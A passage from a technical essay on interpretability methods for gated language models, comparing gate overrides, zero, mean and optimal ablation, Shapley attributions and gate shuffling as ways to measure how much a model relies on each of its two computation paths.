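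*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) reports a unigram entropy of about 10.5 bits, or 7.3 nats, for English web text. This was with a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens built by byte-pair encoding, the method that GPT-2's tokenizer also uses. The figure for the dual-path model is probably somewhat higher, because GPT-2's vocabulary is three times as large, and a larger vocabulary divides text into fewer and on average rarer tokens. The reported entropy is about 75% of its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If the same percentage held for GPT-2's tokenizer, the entropy would be 8.1 nats, so a value between 7.3 and 8.1 nats seems a reasonable guess.

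By this measure, the single-path models barely work. Their losses, from 7.57 to 8.66, are about the same as or worse than a token-frequency table's. With both gates at 1, the losses of 8.54 to 9.21 are worse than the table's on every dataset. Only the model with both gates at 0.5 clearly benefits from the context, and it doesn't benefit much on TriviaQA, where its loss is 6.71. The comparison is rough for individual datasets. GSM8K uses a narrow range of words and many digits, so a table built from it would have a loss below 7.3, while the names in TriviaQA would probably make its table's loss higher.

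*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) suggests what a loss at this level would mean in an ordinary training run. The study compared models' predictions at successive points in training with the frequencies of single tokens and with the frequencies of tokens given the previous one. Early in training, the predictions of GPT-2 and other models moved towards the single-token frequencies and then towards the pair frequencies, and they became more refined only later. So a dual-path model with one path closed has about the loss of a model near the beginning of its training, which fits the comparison that Frey and colleagues make.

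The overridden model may not behave like a frequency table, though. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can outweigh many good ones. A model that scored 1 nat on half of the tokens and 14.2 on the other half would also average 7.6. It would predict half of the tokens quite well and make confident errors on the rest, whereas a frequency table is mediocre throughout. Measuring how far the overridden model's predictions are from the token frequencies, as *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* did for models in training, would show which of the two it resembles.

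Losses this high also undermine comparisons between the paths. Once a model predicts no better than if it had not read the text, it has lost nearly everything it had learned about context, and a difference of half a nat between two such models is weak evidence about which path did more. Comparisons between datasets are also unreliable, because the loss has to rise by 5.2 to reach 7.3 nats on GSM8K but only by 3.2 on TriviaQA, where the model was much less accurate to begin with. The single-path increases follow the same order, at about 5.5 on GSM8K and 3.6 to 4.2 on TriviaQA. The smaller increases on TriviaQA therefore don't show that trivia questions depend less on having both paths.

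### Fixing the gate of a recurrent transformer

An override can push the loss beyond uniform guessing. Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, did this with a looped model whose gate decides how much of the old state to keep after each pass. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, process the text once. A shared group of layers then runs several times, and a last few layers, the coda, prepare the prediction. After pass r, the model computes

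h^(r) = g^(r) · h^(r−1) + (1 − g^(r)) · o^(r)

Here h^(r−1) is the state before the pass and o^(r) is the output of the shared layers. The gate g^(r) has a separate value for every entry of every token's state. The weights on h^(r−1) and o^(r) sum to 1, as in a highway network, but the gate values have the opposite meaning, so 1 copies the old state and 0 overwrites it with o^(r).

The model in the test has one prelude layer, five shared layers that run six times, and five coda layers, with 293 million parameters in all. Hegazy and colleagues fixed every gate value at 1 and then at 0, and compared the validation losses:

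| Gate | What each pass does to the state | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Blends old state and new output | 2.68 |
| Fixed at 1 | Leaves it unchanged | 5.26 |
| Fixed at 0 | Replaces it entirely | 12.03 |

The paper's commentary on this result doesn't match its equation. Hegazy and colleagues call the setting with the gate at 0 the "no-recurrence" ablation and take its loss of 12.03 as proof that the repeated passes are essential. But according to the equation, a gate of 0 gives h^(r) = o^(r), so all six passes run and each one writes its full output into the state. Fixing the gate at 1 cancels the recurrence, because it gives h^(r) = h^(r−1). The paper's code listing has the same formula. The losses are consistent with this too, since the loss of 5.26 with the gate at 1 is the same as when the model decodes the prelude's output without running the shared layers.

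Removing the effect of the recurrence raises the loss by 2.58 nats, and the model still predicts much better than a table of token frequencies. Removing the copying raises the loss by 9.35 nats, to 12.03. Uniform guessing over this model's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.82. The model can only do worse than that by giving high probabilities to wrong tokens.

The values of the learned gates may explain why the two settings differ so much. The gates averaged between about 0.82 and 0.87, depending on the pass, and fewer than one value in 10,000 was below 0.05. With these gates, the first pass moved the state by 18% of its distance from the shared layers' output, and the sixth pass moved it by less than 7%. A gate of 0 moves the state the full distance on every pass, 5 to 15 times as far.

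A gate of 1 is much closer to the model's normal values. Between a fifth and a third of the learned gate values were above 0.95, and all of them started training at about 0.98. The state that reaches the coda is also somewhat like those it received in training, because Hegazy and colleagues trained the model with a random number of passes between one and six, so the coda often received the state after a single pass. That state has a similarity of 0.996 to the prelude's output, on a standard index where 1 means that two sets of hidden states are identical up to rotation and scaling.

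The override that cancelled the shared layers' work thus did far less harm than the one that let all of it through. This is likely because the first used familiar gate values, while the second used values that the model had almost never produced. The loss increases therefore probably don't measure the value of what each override removes. If they did, copying the old state would be more than three times as valuable as everything the five shared layers compute in six passes.

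## How the replacement value changes the answer

To test a model without its deep path, the experimenter has to choose what replaces the path, because the layer must still pass something on. The experimenter can set the deep gate to 0, hold it at its average, or leave the gate alone and replace the path's output. These choices can produce very different losses, even with the same weights and test text.

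Researchers call such a replacement an ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can raise the loss. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers needed. In spoofing, the replacement value itself does harm. It may resemble the value for some other input, or it may contradict the rest of the hidden state, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Only the increase in loss from deletion measures what the component contributed. Spoofing probably explains much of the increase in the gated recurrent transformer's loss, which rose above that of uniform guessing when its gates were fixed at 0.

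### Seven ways to take out the deep path

The table shows the output of one dual-path layer under seven replacements for the deep path. Swapping the subscripts gives the versions for the wide path. A bar marks an average over tokens, and a prime marks a value from another token or text.

| Replacement | Layer output | Run by Frey and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep gate at 0, wide gate as learned | g_w x + g_w D_w | No |
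| Deep gate at 0, wide gate at 1 | x + D_w | Yes |
| Deep gate at 0, wide gate raised to g_d + g_w | (g_d + g_w) x + (g_d + g_w) D_w | No |
| Deep gate at its layer average | (ḡ_d + g_w) x + ḡ_d D_d + g_w D_w | No |
| Deep gate from another input | (g_d′ + g_w) x + g_d′ D_d + g_w D_w | Only as a shuffle of the gates within a sequence |
| Deep path's output replaced with its input | (g_d + g_w) x + g_w D_w | No |
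| Deep path's update replaced with the best constant, a* | (g_d + g_w) x + g_d a* + g_w D_w | No |

The earlier example has x = (2, 1), D_d = (0, 1.2), D_w = (1, 0), g_d = 0.6 and g_w = 0.2. The learned gates give an output of (1.8, 1.52), while the first three replacements give (0.6, 0.2), (3, 1) and (2.4, 0.8). These three outputs point in the same direction because a layer with a closed deep gate can only output a multiple of h_wide. After normalisation, the next layer therefore receives practically the same input in all three cases. The results differ when that layer adds its update to the unnormalised state, which has length 0.63, 3.16 or 2.53 respectively.

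All three also change the weight of the wide update relative to the input. With the learned gates, the layer adds D_w at a quarter of the weight of x (0.2 against 0.8), but closing the deep gate makes the two weights equal, whatever the wide gate's value.

The third replacement keeps the input scale by adding the deep gate's weight to the wide path's, much as Javadov rescaled the remaining routing weights. In a dual-path layer, the raised gate can reach values close to 2, which a sigmoid can't produce. If the learned gates sum to 1, the third replacement is the same as the second.

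Replacing a gate's value with its average, or with its value on another input, keeps the deep path running and tests whether it matters which gate value a token gets. The average isn't always a typical value, though. In the late layers, the gates form two opposite clusters, and the average may lie between them, where few tokens are.

Borrowing only one of the two gates can create a pair that the model wouldn't naturally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that combining coordinates from two natural states can produce an unnatural one. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. Similarly,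 if one late-layer token has deep and wide gates of about (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), taking the deep gate from the first and the wide gate from the second gives (1, 1). Frey and colleagues found the highest losses when they applied that pair throughout the model. Taking both gates from the same token avoids the problem.

Replacing the deep path's output with its input is the only replacement in the table that removes D_d alone. In the example, it gives (1.8, 0.8), which differs from the learned output by the deep path's gated update, (0, 0.72). An experimenter would just need to set h_deep to x before the gates apply. The deep gate still affects the layer through the input scale, so the test removes the path's computation but keeps the information about the token in the gate's value.

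### The constant that minimises the loss

Zero is only one possible constant. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component, and therefore choose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[ℒ(M(X; a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the original model's prediction for a random input X, M(X; a) is its prediction when a replaces the component's value, and ℒ measures the distance between the two. Optimal ablation chooses a to minimise the average of this distance. An experimenter could instead choose a to minimise the cross-entropy on the actual text, which would suit the dual-path model because its other results are reported as cross-entropy.

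There is no formula for a*, so it has to be found by search. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average value and updates it using the gradient of the loss for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation data has not improved for 150 steps. Removing the deep path from all 16 layers of the dual-path model would mean fitting one vector of 768 numbers per layer, or 12,288 in total. This is far fewer than the model's 483 million weights, which stay fixed.

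No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than a*. If an experimenter draws the replacement at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses for each possible value, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. This argument covers zero, the mean and a random draw from other inputs. None of these replacements keeps any information about the input in the component, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss relative to a* entirely to spoofing.

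That extra damage can make up most of the total. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model must name the correct one of two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as random draws and 33.0% as much as the mean. They also compared each method with a more careful replacement, the component's value on the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation ranked the components in much the same order as this replacement did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

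In a dual-path layer, replacing the path's output with its input is the same as setting D_d to the constant 0. The loss with a* can't be higher than the loss with 0 unless the search for a* fails, and the gap between the two would measure how much damage comes from zero being a poor replacement. This comparison requires treating the update D_d as the component, because replacing the whole output, h_deep, with a constant would also remove the share of the input that the deep gate passes on.

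Optimal ablation can err in the other direction, making the deep path look more dispensable than it is. The constant is the same for every input, but it can still encode what the inputs have in common. For example, a vector fitted to GSM8K might raise the probability of digits and equals signs. Fitting a* on general web text and using the same vectors for all three datasets would reduce this risk.

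### Damage from unnatural values

Image models provide a clear case of zero ablation overstating reliance. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) examines registers, which are extra tokens that represent no part of the image and give the model room for intermediate results. Setting the registers to zero after every layer of a small DINOv3 model reduced its image classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their average values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images kept accuracy between 62.0% and 62.1%. So accuracy hardly depended on what the registers contained, as long as it was plausible.

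The same experiment also shows that zeroing isn't always misleading. Accuracy fell to 0.1% whether the class token, which summarises the whole image, was replaced with its average or with zero. The class token and the registers could not have been distinguished by zero ablation alone, since both looked important. The dual-path results are similarly ambiguous, because the losses under a closed gate don't show whether the model needs the deep path's update for each particular token or would do nearly as well with a typical one.

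Realistic values can also do more harm than zeros. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a component with swapping in its value from another prompt in *Beyond Importance*. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the output of its first feed-forward block with the output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th place in the model's ranking of next tokens. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, the mean squared change in the correct answer's lead over a wrong one was 2.31 times as large for swapping as for zeroing. This is a very direct form of spoofing, because the block supplied information from the wrong prompt. If the wide path does store facts, replacing a token's wide update with another token's could easily do more harm than removing it.

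An experimenter can measure how unusual the altered states are by comparing them with the unaltered ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports a 2026 check of this kind on Google's Gemma 3 model, using the cosine between the hidden states and the ratio of their lengths. The cosines stayed above 0.99 and the ratios between 0.91 and 1.10, so the states were about as close as those from two ordinary trials. The study also made the same change at the next token position. That moved the state about as far from normal but had almost no effect on the model's stated confidence, so disturbance alone couldn't explain the effect at the original position. In the dual-path model, comparing lengths layer by layer would reveal the doubling that occurs when both gates are set to 1.

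An unusual state isn't necessarily a problem, though. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't. Doubling the hidden state after the dual-path model's last layer would be harmless because the final normalisation cancels it, but doubling it after the first layer halves the relative weight of every later update.

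### When zero is good enough

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model", but its main experiments use zero ablation, with mean ablation as a check. Zeroing is still useful because it requires no reference data or search, so other researchers can repeat it exactly. It also removes more than mean ablation does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head mainly adds the same useful vector every time, mean ablation will have little effect. In the study's preliminary tests, mean ablation often failed to separate groups of heads clearly. The study therefore treats a large drop under zero ablation as evidence that the model depends on the heads being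 present at all, but not as an exact measure of their effect.

Replacing with zeros and replacing with means often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five heads most important for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing weights with their matrix's overall average, which was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, had nearly the same effect as replacing them with zeros.

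Whether zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results seems to depend on how far the average activation is from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared accuracy drops under the two methods in seven language models. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in the five whose average activations were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where they often weren't. A similar check on the dual-path model would take little compute. If the average of D_d is short compared with a typical D_d, replacing the path's output with its input should give about the same result as mean ablation.

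The gates need a separate check because a sigmoid's average is never zero. It is fairly common for the deep gate to be closed while the wide gate is open in the late layers, but unusual in the first five. The wide-only override may therefore be a reasonable test for late layers but a poor one for early layers.

### Dividing the credit between the paths

The two single-path loss increases overlap, so they can't serve as each path's share of the model's performance. Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory, divide a joint result into shares that add up to it. The method goes through every order in which the players could join the game, records how much each player improves the result on joining, and averages each player's improvements over all the orders.

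Frey and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, but their GSM8K losses include every number needed to do so except the loss with neither path. If "neither" means setting both gates to 0 in every layer, that loss is 10.83 nats, the same as uniform guessing (again assuming no output bias).

If the deep path joins first, it lowers the loss by 3.14 nats, from 10.83 to 7.68 (differences are computed before rounding). The wide path then lowers it by 5.54, to the learned model's 2.15. If the wide path joins first, it lowers the loss by 3.25, and the deep path then lowers it by 5.43. Averaged over the two orders, the deep path's share is 4.28 nats and the wide path's is 4.39.

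In the final step of each order, adding the second path also changes the first path's gate, because the single-path losses come from gates of 1 and 0, while the loss of 2.15 comes from the learned gates. Setting both gates to 1 would be a more consistent definition of "both on". Another option is to set both to 0.5, which keeps the input scale at 1.

| Meaning of "both on" | Loss | Deep path's share | Wide path's share |
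|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | 2.148 | 4.28 | 4.39 |
| Both gates at 0.5 | 4.744 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| Both gates at 1 | 8.541 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

The shares shrink by about three quarters between the top and bottom rows, although the model and the text are the same. In the bottom row, removing the deep path from the full pair lowers the loss by 0.97 nats, and removing the wide path lowers it by 0.86. The input scale of 2, which drops to 1 when either gate closes, is a more likely cause than each path making the other's predictions worse.

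The gap between the two shares is 0.11 nats in every row. It equals the difference between the two single-path losses, 7.684 and 7.574, because the other terms cancel. So with only two paths, Shapley values can't improve the comparison between the paths and only change the total split between them.

That total also depends on what "neither" means. If both paths returned their input and the input scale were 1, every layer would copy its input, and the final prediction would depend only on the current token's embedding. Frey and colleagues' models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the model would probably predict the current token again at every position. Confident errors of that kind could raise the loss above 10.83. Each extra nat of loss would add half a nat to each path's share.

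### Overrides at one layer

Replacing the deep path's output with its input in one layer would leave the other 15 layers intact. Repeating this for each layer and each path would take 32 runs per dataset. Even a crude override, such as setting both gates to 1, would be easier to interpret in a single layer because it would double the state only once.

These runs would also test whether the deep share predicts how much the model relies on the deep path. If it does, removing that path should generally reduce performance more in the last two layers than in layers 2 to 9, where its mean share is lower. The comparison would have its own bias, because an error in an early layer passes through more later layers, which may amplify or partly correct it.

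Javadov's experiment on Attention Residuals comes closest to this design. Javadov removed each source from the early, middle or late third of the layers. Removing attention access to the older blocks in the last third lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.73, while removing it in either of the other thirds changed it by less than 0.1, a difference that an average over the whole model would hide.

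But separate effects don't have to add up to the joint effect. When Javadov removed the current block from the feed-forward sublayers one third at a time, the removals made the model worse by 1.12, 0.49 and 0.12, for a total of 1.73. Removing it from all of them at once made the model worse by only 1.25. The joint effect can also be larger than the sum, as when layers can compensate for each other's removal. The dual-path model would therefore need some runs on pairs or groups of layers as well as single-layer runs.

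### Moving a path gradually from its learned value

An experimenter can also remove a path by degrees. Let t run from 0 to 1 in

y(t) = (g_d + g_w) x + (1 − t) g_d D_d + g_w D_w

At t = 0 the layer is as learned, and at t = 1 its deep update is gone. Small values of t keep the hidden state close to its normal value, so plotting loss against t would show the value of t at which the loss starts to rise.

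*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies graded interventions of this kind to neurons in four language models judging statements true or false. It pairs each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. It places every activation value on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint.

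Setting a neuron's activation to 0 does not always remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, so the neutral value is 2. On this scale, an activation of 0 puts the true statement at −2, past the normal value for a false statement, and the false statement at +2, twice its normal signal. In both cases, zeroing pushes the model towards "false".

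Between −1 and +1, the effects of most of the later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested changed nearly linearly. Lines fitted to three points explained 65 to 91% of the variation at intermediate points, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the effect of a mild intervention can't be estimated by scaling down the effect of an extreme one. In models where two neurons carried much of the signal, a small shift in both changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, which is another reason not to add up single-layer results.

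The loss of the dual-path model probably wouldn't rise linearly from t = 0. Training adjusts the gains inside each path, and lowering a gain has roughly the same effect as shrinking that path's update. If training has brought the loss close to a minimum, a small uniform reduction in the update should hardly change the average loss on text like the training data, however important the path is. Near a minimum, the loss typically rises with the square of the change, so removing 10% of the update might raise the loss by only about 1% as much as the same curve would predict for removing all of it. A flat start would therefore be weak evidence that the model can do without the deep path.

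The rest of the curve would be more informative. If the loss stayed proportional to t² up to t = 1, that would suggest that full removal continues the same process as mild weakening. A sudden jump could mean that the hidden state had left the range the later layers can handle, or that the wide path had been compensating for the deep path up to that point. Measuring the curve again with a* in place of the missing part of the update, so that t a* is added to (1 − t) D_d, could help distinguish these explanations. If the jump disappeared, the out-of-range hidden state probably caused it.

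## Shuffling the gates between tokens

A global override gives every token the same pair of gates. It therefore erases both the general level of the gates in each layer and the differences between tokens. A gate shuffle leaves the level alone. The model computes its gates as usual, and the experimenter then gives each token the gates of another token in the same sequence. If π is a random reordering of the positions, the layer's output for the token at position t becomes

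y_t = g_d(π(t)) · h_deep,t + g_w(π(t)) · h_wide,t

Shuffling the gates between tokens changes only which token gets which value. Each layer keeps the same set of gate values, so their average and spread stay the same, and both paths still run.

### A shuffle of four tokens

Suppose a late layer has these gates for the text "so x = 7". The numbers are invented, and each pair lists the deep gate before the wide gate.

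| Token | Learned gates | Input scale | Takes gates from | Shuffled gates | Input scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | = | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| x | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9 | so | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.0 |
| = | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 | 7 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 | x | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9 |

Both gates average 0.5 before and after the shuffle. The word "so" switches from using almost only the wide path to almost only the deep path, while "=" still leans slightly towards the deep path.

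A shuffle disturbs some tokens much more than others. If a layer's tokens form two clusters, and one cluster holds a share p of them, a random shuffle gives a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the tokens a gate pair from the other cluster. This fraction is at most half. Shuffling probably changes little in the first five layers of the dual-path model, where most tokens have two small gates.

A token can also receive gates from a later position, which the model computed from text that the token shouldn't have access to. This is unlikely to improve the predictions, because the model never learned to use its gates to get information about later text. But it means the test works only on finished text.

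### Losses with shuffled gates

Frey and colleagues shuffled the gates of their 483-million-parameter model. The table compares the result with the override that sets both gates to 0.5.

| Gates | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.148 | 4.129 | 3.026 |
| Shuffled | 2.658 (+0.51) | 5.071 (+0.94) | 3.720 (+0.69) |
| Both at 0.5 | 4.744 (+2.60) | 6.707 (+2.58) | 5.749 (+2.72) |
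| Shuffle increase as a share of the 0.5 increase | 20% | 37% | 25% |

On WikiText-103, shuffling halves the geometric mean probability the model gives to the correct tokens, from 4.9% to 2.4%. The damage is serious, but all three losses stay well below the 7.3 to 8.1 nats estimated for a table of token frequencies. The shuffled model still makes good use of context, so its losses are easier to interpret than those of a model with one path closed.

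Shuffling the gates between tokens raises the loss by 23 to 24% on every dataset. In nats, the increase is largest on TriviaQA and smallest on GSM8K. This doesn't necessarily mean that trivia depends most on giving each token its own gates, because shuffling may add more nats of loss where the model was already predicting badly.

Frey and colleagues conclude that the model relies on each token's own gate values, not only on the gates' average behaviour. They reason that the shuffle preserves the average behaviour and changes only which token gets which values, so the rise in loss must come from tokens having the wrong values.

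Shuffling keeps the average gate the same, but it can change the average length of the gated updates. Suppose the deep updates in the example have lengths 1, 1, 3 and 2, so that the tokens with larger deep gates also have longer deep updates. The gated deep updates then have an average length of 1.1 with the learned gates and 0.9 after the shuffle. Some of the loss could come from this overall weakening of the deep path.

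Shuffling changes only the match between tokens and gates when each layer is considered on its own. Across the whole model, later layers also receive altered inputs, as they do under a global override, and attention carries these changes to other tokens.

### The missing test with average gates

Shuffling the gates between tokens, which keeps their learned distribution, does 63% to 80% less damage than setting both gates to 0.5. Losing the match between tokens and gates therefore seems to cause the smaller part of the damage from the 0.5 setting. Most of it probably comes from forcing every layer to the same level, including the early layers whose learned gates are much smaller.

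The percentages aren't an exact division, though, because the 0.5 override gives all tokens the same gates, while a shuffle gives many tokens gates that suit a very different token. An intermediate test would set each gate to its average in that layer for every token. Comparing this test with the 0.5 override would isolate the effect of setting the gates to the wrong level, and comparing it with the learned gates would show what the model loses when all tokens get the same gates. Frey and colleagues report no such test.

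A rough calculation gives an estimate of the damage from replacing every token's gate with the average. Suppose the loss rises with the square of a gate's distance from its learned value, at the same rate for every token, and that changes to different gates don't interact. If every token gets the average gate, the mean squared distance is the variance of the gates. If every token gets a random token's gate, it is twice the variance, because the token's own gate and the borrowed one both vary around the average. Average gates would then raise the loss half as much as shuffled ones, by about 0.26 nats on GSM8K, 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.35 on WikiText-103. Losing the differences between tokens would account for only 10 to 18% of the damage from the 0.5 override.

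The true figures could well be higher, since few tokens in the late layers may have gates near the average. An average for each sequence would be a closer comparison to a shuffle within a sequence than an average over the whole dataset. The shuffle keeps differences between texts, such as a generally higher deep gate in a mathematics problem, while an average over the whole dataset would remove them.

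### Three details of the shuffle

Frey and colleagues describe the shuffle in only one sentence. They write that it preserves the distribution of (g_d, g_w), which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that a token's two gates move together as a pair. Moving them independently would be a much harsher test. In the example, shuffling only the deep gates would give "so" the pair (0.9, 0.9), with an input scale of 1.8. With independent shuffling, the standard deviation of the input scale across tokens would typically rise from 0.07 to about 0.41. Part of the loss would then come from amplifying some tokens and shrinking others, so not all of it could be attributed to a poor choice between paths.

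They also don't specify whether all 16 layers share one reordering. If they do, each token gets another token's complete set of gates, a combination the model actually produced. If each layer has its own reordering, a token gets gates from up to 16 different tokens, and the shuffle breaks any coordination between layers. For instance, the model might have learned to use the wide path in layer 6 and the deep path in layer 14 for the same tokens.

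Separate reorderings in each layer would also change how the input scale compounds. If half of the tokens have an input scale of 1.1 in every layer and the other half have 0.9, these compound to 4.6 and 0.19 over 16 layers. Using the same reordering in every layer keeps those two overall scales and only changes which tokens get them. With a new reordering in each layer, a typical token would get each scale eight times, for an overall scale of 0.92. No token had that overall scale before, even though each layer still has the same set of gates.

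If the model computes the gates during the shuffled run, those from the second layer onwards come from hidden states that earlier shuffles have altered, and their average may drift from the learned one. Recording all the gates in an ordinary run and shuffling the recorded values would prevent this. Without knowing which method produced the losses, it's hard to be sure that the shuffle preserved the learned distribution in every layer.

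### Permutation importance

The gate shuffle is close to a standard statistical method called permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The data form a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature. To measure a feature's importance, the analyst shuffles its column, leaves the other columns alone, and records how much worse the trained model predicts:

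VI_j = Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x_i^(π,j))) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

Here f is the trained model, L is the loss, y_i is the correct answer for row i, and x_i^(π,j) is row i with a shuffled value in column j. In the gate shuffle, the rows are tokens, the shuffled columns are the gates, and L is cross-entropy. The loss increase is the sum divided by the number of tokens.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this method can badly mislead when features depend on each other and the model is flexible. They later revised the paper with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. Their example is a medical model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, so the importance score depends partly on the model's predictions for impossible cases absent from its training data.

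One test used simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1. When all features were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. With a correlation parameter of 0.9 between features 1 and 2, the forests and neural networks ranked those two above features 3 to 5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

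A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on feature 1, but feature 2 was strongly correlated with it, so the training data lay close to a diagonal line. Far from that line, the forest had almost no training data, and its predictions wrongly varied with feature 2. Shuffling feature 2 moved many cases into those regions, which made an irrelevant feature look important. The predictions of neural networks trained on such data also differed much more from one network to another away from the diagonal.

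Hooker and Mentch also prove that in a linear regression with squared error, shuffling a feature raises the loss by an average of 2β_j² Σ(x_ij − x̄_j)², where β_j is the feature's fitted weight and x̄_j is its average. The 2 arises for the same reason as the factor of two between shuffled and average gates.

### Does the objection apply to gates?

A dual-path model meets both conditions for misleading results. It is highly flexible, and its gates depend completely on its other variables, because each layer computes them from the hidden state that also enters the two paths. Each hidden state therefore has only one possible pair of gates. Unless the borrowed pair happens to be identical, shuffling gives a token a combination of hidden state and gates that the trained model can't produce.

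The effect is mild within the layer, because the layer's output is a linear function of the gates when both path outputs are fixed, and shuffling gave misleading results for other models but not for linear ones. Later layers are more likely to cause misleading results because they apply non-linear functions to the altered state.

The way the paths learn makes the problem worse in late layers. During training, each path's gate multiplies the error signal that the path receives from a token. With a wide gate of 0.05, the wide path therefore receives only a twentieth of the signal it would receive with a gate of 1. If a shuffle gives this token a wide gate of 0.95, the layer adds the wide path's update at nearly full strength, even though training did little to shape that update for tokens of that kind.

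The loss increase probably overstates how useful it is to choose gates token by token. Even if a model trained with constant gates would have performed just as well, shuffling would still damage the existing model, because its paths adapted to gates that differ between tokens. But Frey and colleagues make the narrower claim that the trained model relies on each token having its own gates. It does predict worse when tokens lose them, whether the cause is a poor choice of path or an unfamiliar combination.

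Shuffling the gates of a random 1% of tokens would show how much of the increase in loss comes from errors that build up across the sequence. The context would stay almost normal, so the loss at the shuffled tokens would mostly reflect their own wrong gates. The loss at later tokens would show how far the disturbance spreads. If the loss at the shuffled tokens rose much less than it does in a full shuffle, most of the reported increase would have to come from errors accumulating in the context.

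### Shuffling within a token type

One remedy for the extrapolation problem is to draw a feature's new values from those that are plausible given the other features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. They first convert every feature to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values inside the range of the data. In an example with two strongly correlated features, ordinary shuffling scattered points far from the data, while their method kept every point within the original cloud.

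This can't work directly for gates, because the hidden state predicts them perfectly. With no errors to shuffle, every token would keep its own gates. The experimenter has to hold fixed something coarser than the full hidden state, and the type of token is an obvious choice. Tokens would then swap gates only with others of the same type. In "3 + 4 = 7", the three digits could swap gates with one another, as could "+" and "=".

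Shuffling gates only among tokens of the same type would test whether the gates depend on context as well as type. If they depend mainly on type, with a high deep gate for all punctuation and a low one for all adverbs, for example, this shuffle should do little harm. If it raised the loss nearly as much as the full shuffle, the gates must also depend on context, so that one "7" gets a different gate from another. The part-of-speech tags that Frey and colleagues assigned for their analysis of deep shares would be enough to run this test. Rare types would need swaps between sequences, since they may have only one token in a sequence.

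The types could be narrower still, so that a comma swaps gates only with other commas. The shuffle would then disrupt only the differences between gates that come from context. This version can also help check the code. The first layer computes its gates from the token's embedding, before attention has brought in any context. Unless the model adds position information to the embeddings, identical tokens have identical gates in that layer, so shuffling them there alone should leave the loss unchanged.

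For a gentler test, the experimenter could borrow the prediction-error method and shuffle only each token's deviation from the average of its type. Adding the shuffled deviations before the sigmoid function would keep every gate between 0 and 1, whereas adding them to the gates themselves could give impossible values, such as 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

### Shuffled routing codes in arithmetic

*Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) compares shuffling with random replacement and removal in the same model. The method trains a language model to choose from a small set of codes as it processes text. Each code has a learned vector, which the model adds to its hidden state. The choice of code is discrete, while a gate's value is continuous, but both adjust the computation for each part of the text.

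The comparison used a tiny transformer with two layers and about 100,000 parameters, trained to add and subtract six-digit numbers. The model picks one of 30 codes for each digit of the answer. Shuffling rearranges the codes within an answer, random replacement draws each code afresh from all 30, and removal replaces every code with the same "unknown" vector. The hardest additions have a chain of carries, as in 959,271 + 40,756 = 1,000,027. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved, with 100 problems for each chain length.

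| Problems | Learned codes | Shuffled | Random | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 carries in a row | 96 | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 carries in a row | 99 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
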